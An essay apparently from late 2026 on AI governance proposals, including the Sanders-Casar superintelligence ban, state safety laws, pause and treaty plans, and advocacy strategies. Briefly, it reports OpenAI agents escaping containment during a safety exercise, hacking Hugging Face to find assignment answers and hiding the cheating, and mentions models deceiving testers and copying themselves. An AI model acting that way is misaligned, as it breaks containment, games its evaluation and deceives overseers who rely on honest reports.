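A bill that requires AI testing can also prepare for much stronger measures. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would give the Department of Energy 90 days to start testing advanced AI. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, testers would try to get round models' safeguards with sophisticated prompts known as jailbreaks. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also draw up options for controlling superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and the copy of the bill on Congress.wiki lists nationalisation as one of them. Within 360 days Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results. A legislator who voted for the bill to find out whether the danger is real could therefore face a proposal to nationalise the industry a year later.

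Liability laws require less of a company in advance. Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act would let people sue over harm from defective AI products, much as they can sue a carmaker. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (2025), lists co-sponsors from both parties. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to prevent harm it would have to pay for. That threat works poorly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody would be alive to sue after an extinction.

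A licence moves the burden of proof to the developer, who has to satisfy an official before going ahead. A duty to keep a working off switch, such as the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, is less burdensome. But an off switch helps only if the developer notices the problem before the model copies itself to somebody else's servers.

Commitments that take effect only when a danger is measured appeal to people who disagree about the risk. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary should expect that no model will reach the threshold and that the commitment will restrict almost nothing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it below that level. The weakness is that the companies set the thresholds, run most of the tests and can change the promise. Anthropic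 has already dropped its commitment to stop even if other companies don't.

### How much confidence each request needs

A government usually has to choose a measure before it knows whether the danger is real. If the danger is real, suppose the measure brings a net benefit B. If it isn't, the government eventually finds out and repeals the measure, having lost c a year for n years. With q as the probability that the danger is real, the measure is worth adopting when

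q × B > (1 − q) × c × n

which means that q has to exceed cn/(B + cn). A costly measure has a high c, and one that is hard to reverse has a high n, so both need more confidence. The figures below are invented, but they show how much difference this makes.

| Measure | Yearly cost if unneeded | Years until repeal | Confidence needed if B is $1 trillion | Confidence needed if B is $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
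| Incident reporting | $1 billion | 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Outside testing | $5 billion | 2 | 1% | 0.1% |
| National pause | $200 billion | 2 | 29% | 4% |
| Worldwide treaty | $200 billion | 20 | 80% | 29% |

The treaty costs the same per year as the pause, and justifying it requires far more confidence only because it takes longer to undo. Its supporters would object to assigning both the same benefit, since a national pause might just move the danger abroad. If the treaty's benefit were $10 trillion and the pause's were $1 trillion, justifying either would require the same confidence. If human survival is worth $600 trillion, as Posner estimates, justifying a treaty that was certain to prevent extinction would require only 0.7 percent confidence. Bostrom would put the yearly cost much higher, because he counts the people who die while waiting.

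The calculation also assumes that a government can discover its mistake. It probably can under a reporting rule, because the reports accumulate, but a successful ban produces no such evidence. If no catastrophe happens, supporters can say that the ban worked and opponents can say that it was unnecessary, and the ban might stay in force for decades regardless of who is right.

### The two conditions of October 2025

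The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 proposes prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be ..." and strong public buy-in. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak among the signatories.

Developers would have to meet both conditions, so neither a popular vote nor scientists' agreement that superintelligence is safe would be enough alone. The public might refuse even a system that everyone agreed was safe, for example because it would leave most people without work. The requirement for public support comes close to Häggström's demand that a majority of the world's population consent, although the statement doesn't specify whether "public" means one country or all of them.

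The statement also doesn't specify who would judge whether developers have met the conditions. If a fifth of AI researchers still expected disaster, some people would call the rest a broad consensus and others would not. The vagueness made it easier for people who agree on little else to sign, but a legislator would have to remove it. A law would also have to define how close to superintelligence a company may come, since the statement leaves companies free to keep improving today's models up to a limit it doesn't define.

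### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, tried to draw that line in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. The announcement referred to the July attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating.

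The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence in those three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), covered any system that matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the introduced bill covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. That definition is harder to meet, since a system could match people at many tasks without beating them at most. Neither wording makes clear whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert in each field.

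The bill also counts a system as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No regulator could safely test for that directly, so the bill adds a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the ability to:

- automate AI research and development or greatly accelerate it
- get round restrictions to hack into computers
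- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including for use inside a company. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years in some cases.

Besides the permanent ban, the bill would impose a pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, slightly above that level, so the pause would cover every frontier model since then. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public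 deployment. The new department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

The pause would end once a department had hired its staff and written its rules, even if nobody had learned how to control a superintelligence. A president who disliked the law might appoint people who would write lax rules quickly, while one who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty. The October 2025 statement instead requires scientific agreement, which a government cannot produce by hiring staff.

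### Would the bill outlaw AI that already exists?

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the bill would ban systems for what they might do and would make today's frontier models illegal. Its best evidence was a press release in which the bill's sponsors said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Both traits are on the bill's banned list. The article also objected that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

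As Reason pointed out, the bill covers systems that "automate" research as well as those that "greatly" accelerate it. The sponsors might reply that not every model that helps with research "greatly" accelerates it, but that qualifier doesn't apply to "automate". In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of the company's use of AI in research, and people could argue about whether a doubling is great enough to meet the bill's wording.

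The trait of deceiving humans is even harder to confine to future systems, because models have already made false statements to researchers in staged tests, and almost any system that writes fluently can write a convincing lie. Congress has banned products by their features before, in the 1994 assault weapons ban. That law covered rifles with certain combinations of parts, such as folding stocks and bayonet mounts, and manufacturers soon sold similar rifles without them. AI developers can't remove the ability to deceive as easily. The law also exempted guns that people already owned. A similar exemption for existing models would address much of the magazine's criticism but leave in use systems that the sponsors call dangerous.

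The criticism is right about the wording. Several of the traits in the bill describe skills that current models already have to some degree, and the bill doesn't say how much of a skill is too much. This undermines Casar's assurance that the bill wouldn't pause all AI. But the criticism doesn't show that a ban on precursors is a bad idea, because anyone who wants to stop superintelligence before it exists has to restrict something that comes earlier, and some of those restrictions will affect useful systems.

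Some people who take the danger seriously also declined to support the Sanders-Casar bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposed a permanent ban by one country alone. He was responding to the announcement, before the sponsors published the narrower definition, which doesn't affect his main objection.

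Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cappelletti also reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump told the United Nations that month that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

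In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covers both this bill and the American one. Sobel's is a private member's bill, which seldom becomes law without the government's help. Its supporters present the ban as a matter of national sovereignty. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a speech to MPs that described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

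### AI that builds better AI

In November Casar proposed a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. He posted "Ban RSI" on X and told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority in the next Congress and might win Republican votes. The ban would last until people had better control of the situation, so it is closer to a pause than to the permanent prohibition in his larger bill.

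Advocates single out self-improvement because it could shorten the time available to notice and correct mistakes, but it would be hard to prohibit. When asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. A programmer who asks a model to fix a bug in training code is using AI to build AI, and so is a company whose agents design, train and test the next model without supervision. A workable law would have to distinguish these cases, perhaps by limiting how much of the process may run without human approval. To enforce it, inspectors would need access to a company's internal work.

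Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, have proposed the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, measure and track AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Whitesides's office presented the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

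Justifying monitoring takes much less confidence in the danger than justifying a ban, and the results could supply the definition that Casar's proposal lacks. However, monitoring wouldn't slow anyone down. If self-improvement is already speeding up, Congress might receive the measurements too late for them to be useful.

### Pauses, slowdowns and treaties

PauseAI's proposed halt would exempt narrow systems, such as software that reads medical scans. Developers could resume training general systems once they could guarantee that a system was safe, which puts the whole burden of proof on them. No complex software has ever met that standard, so the temporary pause would in practice be a ban unless regulators accepted something less than a guarantee.

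Company leaders attach a different condition. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), a press release for a separate bill on data centres, collected several of their statements. Demis Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also stopped. In February Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Such promises require nothing of the companies until others act, but they give governments a reason to negotiate, because an agreement would remove the companies' stated objection.

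The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants a deal of this kind and published a plan in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen helped write it. They had earlier written *AI 2027*, a disaster scenario that Vice President JD Vance read. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, they don't think people can prevent superintelligence, so they propose slowing its development to give society time to prepare. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", and several companies in several countries would advance slowly and openly. Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose everything except their model weights, so that outsiders can check their safety work.

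The plan offers more than a permanent ban to people who want the benefits of superintelligence, and spreading the work across countries might stop one government or company from gaining too much power. But it depends on many years of cooperation between rivals, and in Gan's model, it took less than three years for monitoring an agreement to pause to cost more than it was worth. Publishing methods openly might also help a cheat, who could copy them and run them in secret. Kokotajlo acknowledged the political difficulty but said it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

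The strictest proposals develop the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people know how to make it safe. It is written partly for readers who think the risk of extinction is "only" 10 percent, and it concedes that no government will adopt the agreement tomorrow.

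A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets an unusually strong rule on the burden of proof. If a developer exceeds the treaty's limits without the supervising agency's permission, everyone has to assume that the developer is trying to create superintelligence. A laboratory that broke the limits while looking for new medicines couldn't defend itself by explaining its purpose. The rule is harsh but practical, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use much more easily than they can establish a programmer's intent.

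### What California and New York have enacted

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders bill. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

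Under SB 53, companies write their own plans, so a company that promises little can easily keep its promises. The law relies on reporters, researchers and customers to notice weak plans and complain. It makes voluntary commitments enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to make them vaguer.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill than California's SB 53. Alex Bores, the candidate whom Public First Action later supported, was one of its sponsors in the state legislature. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths, and fined them up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the bar on release, brought much of the text into line with SB 53 and cut the highest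 fine to $3 million. It is still stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and the state is creating an office to oversee them. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither law would stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 1 percent can support both, because they cost little and legislators can repeal them quickly. Someone who thinks the risk is 95 percent can also support them, but will consider them far too weak.

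### Building the capacity to act later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make a fuller case for starting with measures like these. They assume that AI might transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. They also assume that governments need a long time to build competent institutions. If officials wait until the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". They therefore argue that governments should prepare now to regulate, without yet imposing heavy rules.

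Some of this overlaps with SB 53, including reporting requirements and protection for whistleblowers. Winter and Bullock also want governments to have:

- secure channels for sharing information about models with close allies
- the staff and tools to test frontier models before release, through both voluntary and mandatory programmes
- comprehensive voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft
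- legal definitions that regulators can update faster than legislators can amend a statute.

The Sanders bill sets a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations, which will cover more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. Flexible definitions would help with this problem, but they also give officials a great deal of power, since an agency that can redefine "frontier model" can decide which companies have to obey the law.

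Winter and Bullock reject the precautionary principle because it offers little guidance and because strict rules might push development to countries with less oversight. They expect their own programme to place a negligible burden on companies, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. That seems right for reporting and sharing information, but mandatory testing could cost companies more, especially if they had to delay a release while waiting for results.

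The approach depends on governments using their new powers in time. An agency might detect a dangerous capability and still do nothing, because the president disagrees or because the companies have become too important to the economy. The approach also assumes that the danger will become visible before it becomes unmanageable. People who expect a superintelligence to deceive its testers reject that assumption, as well as the premise that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. They think development should stop before anyone knows for certain, because a government that waits to keep its options open may find that AI systems have left it unable to act.

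### Do modest laws lead to stronger ones?

Supporters of incremental laws think each one makes the next easier to pass. Reporting rules uncover incidents, which worry voters and legislators, and a new agency employs people who understand the subject. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is an encouraging precedent. In 1987 governments agreed only to halve their use of certain harmful chemicals, but by 1990, with better evidence and substitutes in development, they had agreed to phase them out.

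People who want a halt fear that weaker laws will make one harder to win. A politician who has voted for a transparency law can tell voters that the problem is under control, and companies can point to their compliance when someone proposes stricter rules. Campaigners may also have put years of effort and goodwill into a law that doesn't address their main fear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier development would be enough. The history of nuclear testing gives some support to the worry about partial measures. Public alarm about radioactive fallout helped produce the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. The United States and the Soviet Union then moved their tests underground and carried out more of them than before, and much of the public pressure faded. Countries didn't agree on the text of a comprehensive ban until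 1996, and it has never come into force.

The American record on AI is mixed, and too short to show whether modest laws help or hinder stronger ones. California's SB 53 gave New York something to copy, but Hochul also used it as a reason to weaken a stronger bill. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban a year after Newsom signed SB 53, so the modest law didn't stop them from proposing a drastic one. That doesn't show that SB 53 helped, because the Hugging Face attack happened in between and the ban is unlikely to pass soon.

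Moving from a first agreement to a promise of a full phase-out in three years was fast by diplomatic standards, but people who expect superintelligence within two years can't count on a second round of laws. Those who expect it in 2040 have time for several rounds, provided that the early laws leave room for later ones. A federal reporting law would leave that room if it set a minimum that states could exceed, but not if it overrode stricter state laws, as Anthropic's draft federal bill would have done in some cases.

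## Should advocates persuade insiders or build a mass movement?

Someone has to persuade a legislature to pass AI laws, whether they come in one round or several. Advocates with an insider strategy try to persuade officials, legislators, experts and company staff directly, while those with a mass movement strategy organise large numbers of people to press politicians and companies. In November 2026 a group of nonprofits also turned to the courts, where one judge could in principle order a company to stop.

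Each route is a chain of steps, and it fails if any step does.

| Step | Persuading insiders | Building a movement | Suing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Campaigners get a meeting with a legislator | People become worried enough to join | A plaintiff files a claim |
| 2 | The legislator accepts that the danger is real | Members keep marching, writing letters and voting on the issue | A judge agrees that this plaintiff may sue |
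| 3 | The legislator says so in public | Politicians decide that their seats depend on it | The plaintiff proves that the company broke an existing law |
| 4 | The government adopts a proposal and makes it law | They pass a law that reduces the danger as well as the anger | The judge orders the company to stop, and the order survives appeal |
| Most likely to fail | Step 4 | Step 2 | Step 4 |

### Briefing Parliament

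ControlAI, a London group that briefs legislators about superintelligence, runs the best-documented insider campaign. Its staff started with no contacts in Parliament. According to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, they write to members to ask for a meeting, which two staff usually attend. They explain why experts fear extinction, answer questions, and ask the member to sign a public statement. The statement cites extinction warnings from Nobel laureates and company leaders, and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

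ControlAI wants public signatures because of a theory about common knowledge, which García Martínez sets out in a sequel, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026). According to this theory, a politician who worries privately about extinction has little reason to be the first to mention it, but once enough colleagues have done so, speaking up is easier and members begin to persuade one another. Early on, staffers and MPs told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, an essay from ControlAI's side, describes experts who recommended talking about "current issues" instead.

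That advice was wrong. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a review by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026. Of those, 93 sat at Westminster, about 6 percent of its members, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff did the work. Lgonza and the co-author belong to a group that ControlAI staff founded, and they disclose the conflict of interest.

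According to lgonza, meetings won over about 48.5 percent of members who weren't already supporters. That is lower than the three in four a reader might infer from *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, which lists 112 supporters alongside more than 150 lawmakers briefed. At lgonza's rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so more than a third of the 125 signatories must have joined in some other way. If colleagues persuaded them, this gives the common knowledge theory some support. There is less sign of the acceleration that the theory predicts. García Martínez gave about 70 briefings by mid-May 2025 and about 70 more over the following nine months or so, although her working hours limit that number.

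ControlAI also asks ordinary people to write to their representatives. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature. Meetings work far better than emails for getting a legislator to take a first public position on an unfamiliar subject.

One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now raises practical next steps much earlier. Supporters have since held two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 eleven MPs co-sponsored an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI advised on the amendment and has also briefed the prime minister's office.

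None of this has changed the government's position. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

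Backbenchers and peers can debate a subject, but ministers control most of the time for passing laws, and they hear mainly from industry. For the period from October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is a little unfair because ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers, but that choice is also why its strategy is weakest at the last step, getting the government to act. Hundreds more signatures might eventually make the government's position uncomfortable, but winning over a handful of ministers would change it much faster.

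### Worried staff

Company employees are insiders too, and they can see models that legislators can't. Madison Mills of Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their strongest models could ever be released safely. According to the same report, some thought the problem was fixable, while others said training should stop.

For such worries to reduce the danger, employees have to raise them, executives have to act on them, and the company has to hold back while its rivals carry on. The first two steps may be happening. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. The last step is the hardest because of the race described above.

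Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. As Anthropic told Axios, keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It would protect the public from some kinds of misuse but do little about loss of control, since a company could still give an unreleased model access to its own computers and research.

Google's employees won a clearer victory in 2018, when they protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse. But other contractors took over the work, and Google lost far less by giving up one contract than it would by giving up its most advanced models.

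### Filling the streets

*Where is the AI safety movement?*, published in Waging Nonviolence in June 2025, argued that no movement was holding AI to account. It came from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, and listed five things movements need: a shared grievance, an event that makes it urgent, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and a political system open to change. People had grievances about AI, but these were scattered among screenwriters, people wrongly identified by facial recognition, and others with little connection to one another, and there had not yet been an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl.

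In Britain, something like the missing event came in late summer 2026, when newspapers were full of stories about rogue AI agents and warnings of a 10 percent chance of extinction by the end of the decade. PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023, had consisted of two people outside Google DeepMind's office. Now tens of thousands signed up within days, Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*.

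Far fewer people marched. About 300 had done so in February through King's Cross, the part of London where OpenAI, Google and Meta have offices. On 21 November, PauseAI's supporters walked from the BBC to Downing Street and called for stricter rules. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, put the crowd in the hundreds, whereas Jordan Mills reported around 1,000. Even if 1,000 people marched and only 20,000 signed up in September, no more than one in twenty of them marched.

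The planned march on Washington has the same difficulty. Readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book can pledge to attend, and the march is supposed to go ahead once 100,000 people have done so. The condition makes sense because few people would cross the country for a small rally. But by mid-2026 only a little over 1,000 people had pledged, fewer than one might expect from people who work on AI safety alone.

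Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. They wanted chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else did too. One protester's sign demanded a pause from anyone not "consistently candid", a joke about the OpenAI board's reason for firing Sam Altman in 2023 that few passers-by would have understood.

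Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction would never bring hundreds of people to a protest. The November march in London suggests that he was too pessimistic, but nobody has shown that warnings about extinction can bring out hundreds of thousands, or that people who come once will still be writing to their MPs a year later.

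### Leicht's case against a movement

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that advocates shouldn't try to build a popular movement. He says it would damage the two advantages AI safety had, the credibility of its experts and the public's existing sympathy.

Leicht's argument about sympathy starts with a vote in July 2025, when 99 senators removed a proposed ban on state AI laws from a federal bill. He thinks they did so because the opposition looked genuine. A politician who gets calls from 5,000 angry voters cares less about the callers than about the much larger number of people who may feel the same way. If a few rich donors had recruited the callers, the calls would not have shown how other voters felt, and the ban's supporters could have said so. Worse, opponents might then dismiss genuine public anger as manufactured too.

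Protests would hurt experts by association. Few people know much about AI safety, so a protest might be the first they hear of it, and opponents would use foolish placards to discredit researchers who had nothing to do with the protest. Leicht accepts that moderate groups sometimes benefit from having radicals nearby, but he thinks this happens only when the public can easily tell the two apart. That is harder in AI safety, where the two often share funders.

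He also expects a mass movement to end up making the wrong demands. Useful AI policy changes as the technology does, but large movements find it hard to change direction. A movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level would by now be asking for something unworkable. Britain's Leave campaign united people with very different motives behind a single demand, but after it won, the coalition couldn't move on to another cause. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, whereas nobody can observe the risk of extinction going down. Without such a measure, a movement would tend to drift towards whatever its members were angriest about, such as jobs, the environment or big companies.

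Leicht prefers organising people through narrow groups that each speak for a particular constituency. He gives the example of Encode, which combined its reputation as a youth organisation with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. A mistake by one such group would be less likely to bring down the rest.

Some of this argument is now dated. Leicht wrote that AI safety had no demand as ambitious as leaving the European Union, but a month later the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which is about as ambitious and as easy to fit on a placard. That demand is also less likely to go out of date than a limit on computing power. Incident counts from reports like OpenAI's might be a rough substitute for road death figures, although companies could lower the counts by looking less carefully for incidents.

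His warning about drift has held up better. On 5 December 2026, two weeks after PauseAI's march, Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug also led hundreds of people from the BBC to Downing Street. Pull The Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, was about present harms such as copyright theft and the spread of data centres, and didn't mention extinction or loss of control. Pull The Plug never claimed to be a movement against catastrophic risk, so this isn't a case of capture. But the two marches would have looked much alike to a minister, who might have thought a law on copyright and data centres was a reasonable response to both.

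### The replies

Supporters of a mass movement reply that the insider strategy has already been tried and has achieved too little. Advocates inside government helped bring about President Biden's executive order, Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing rules in the EU's AI Act. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that by late 2025 Trump had revoked the order and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. Supporters also argue that moderation gained advocates nothing with SB 1047, the kind of moderate bill that insiders recommend, because the leading companies still opposed it and Newsom vetoed it.

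That is too harsh, since SB 53 followed a year later and New York then passed its own law. But insiders got both laws by giving up the provisions companies disliked most. Their record suggests they can win disclosure rules and keep some of them, but it includes no example of a legislature restricting development against the industry's wishes.

The other reply, from McCoy, is that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that whichever constituencies have organised will shape the result. Industry lobbyists, populist politicians and opponents of data centres are already doing so. Leicht fears that a broad coalition would push extinction off the agenda. His critics answer that extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, so it has little to lose and needs allies. But allies have little reason to fight for a low-ranking cause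 when a bill needs trimming, so the poll supports Leicht about as well as it supports his critics.

Leicht conceded to Transformer that there is a "huge epistemic gap" between people who think of themselves as insiders and everyone else, and that he has no solution to it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the oldest insiders, spent years treating public persuasion as a distraction but have now written a bestseller and toured with it. In February 2026 they met Bernie Sanders at their Berkeley offices, and seven months later he introduced his bill to ban superintelligence. Nobody can say how much the meeting contributed. It is also hard to classify as either strategy, because it was a private briefing of a politician whose power comes from a mass following.

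Advocacy groups already try both to persuade insiders and to build a mass movement. *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to AI UK* recounts that PauseAI UK, better known for its marches, asked supporters to write to and meet their MPs about making AI companies liable for damage. ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people.

British history also favours combining the two. The People's Pledge, a campaign in lgonza's review that wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, whereas ControlAI had fewer than 50 after sixteen months. It had a huge advantage, because 61 percent of the public already wanted a referendum. Friends of the Earth had less to build on in 2005, when it asked for a binding national climate law, which no country had. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a supportive motion, and a climate bill was in the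 government's programme 18 months after the launch. Besides its letter-writers, the campaign had perhaps ten to twenty people working on Parliament.

The campaign to abolish the slave trade, which PauseAI UK's director Joseph Miller takes as a model, also combined lobbying with popular support. It took twenty years, from 1787 to 1807, and slavery lasted for decades more. Advocates who expect superintelligence before 2030 don't have that much time. One advantage of briefing legislators is that a few people can start right away.

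The insider strategy therefore seems better for putting an unfamiliar danger on the agenda, and public pressure seems necessary for any measure that would cost the industry a lot of money. Leicht's objections are a good reason to build that pressure through groups that are open about their funding and clear about what they want, but a weaker reason not to build it at all.

### Going to court

Advocates can also go to court, which requires neither sympathetic officials nor mass support. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business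 practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Executives faced no consequences for signing a one-sentence statement about extinction risk in 2023, but plaintiffs can now use such statements against them.

The nonprofits first have to show they are entitled to sue. California's main statute on unfair competition requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter the practice it is challenging, which may help the nonprofits. Proving that training a model is unfair will be harder, because the worst harm hasn't happened.

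The biggest obstacle is the remedy, because a state judge would have to halt the main business of several of the world's most valuable companies on a question Congress has so far left open. Judges usually leave such decisions to legislatures. Litigation is also slow. Twenty-one young Americans sued their government over climate change in 2015, and the case ended about a decade later without a trial.

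The suit could still be useful if it fails. If it gets past the first hearings, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which might produce the kind of evidence that Casper and colleagues say companies keep to themselves. But after a clear defeat, the companies could say that a court had heard the case for a halt and rejected it.

### Stop AI and the attack on Altman's home

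Any movement has to decide how far its protests may go. PauseAI doesn't allow its members to do anything illegal. Others have looked for legal ways to be harder to ignore. In September 2025 a handful of people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London, said a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that applying pressure takes "coming every day" and "actually being annoying".

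Stop AI, formed in 2024, is willing to break the law, and members who blocked OpenAI's doors were put on trial. During the trial, in November 2025, the San Francisco Public Defender's Office served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a public event.

Late in 2025 Stop AI expelled one of its co-founders. Another leader said the co-founder had punched him during a disagreement about the organisation. Days after the expulsion, the co-founder disappeared. Members feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack happened, and he was still missing in July 2026. Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence. Stop AI behaved responsibly once it was alarmed, but the headlines were about an activist and a threat, much as Leicht had predicted two months earlier.

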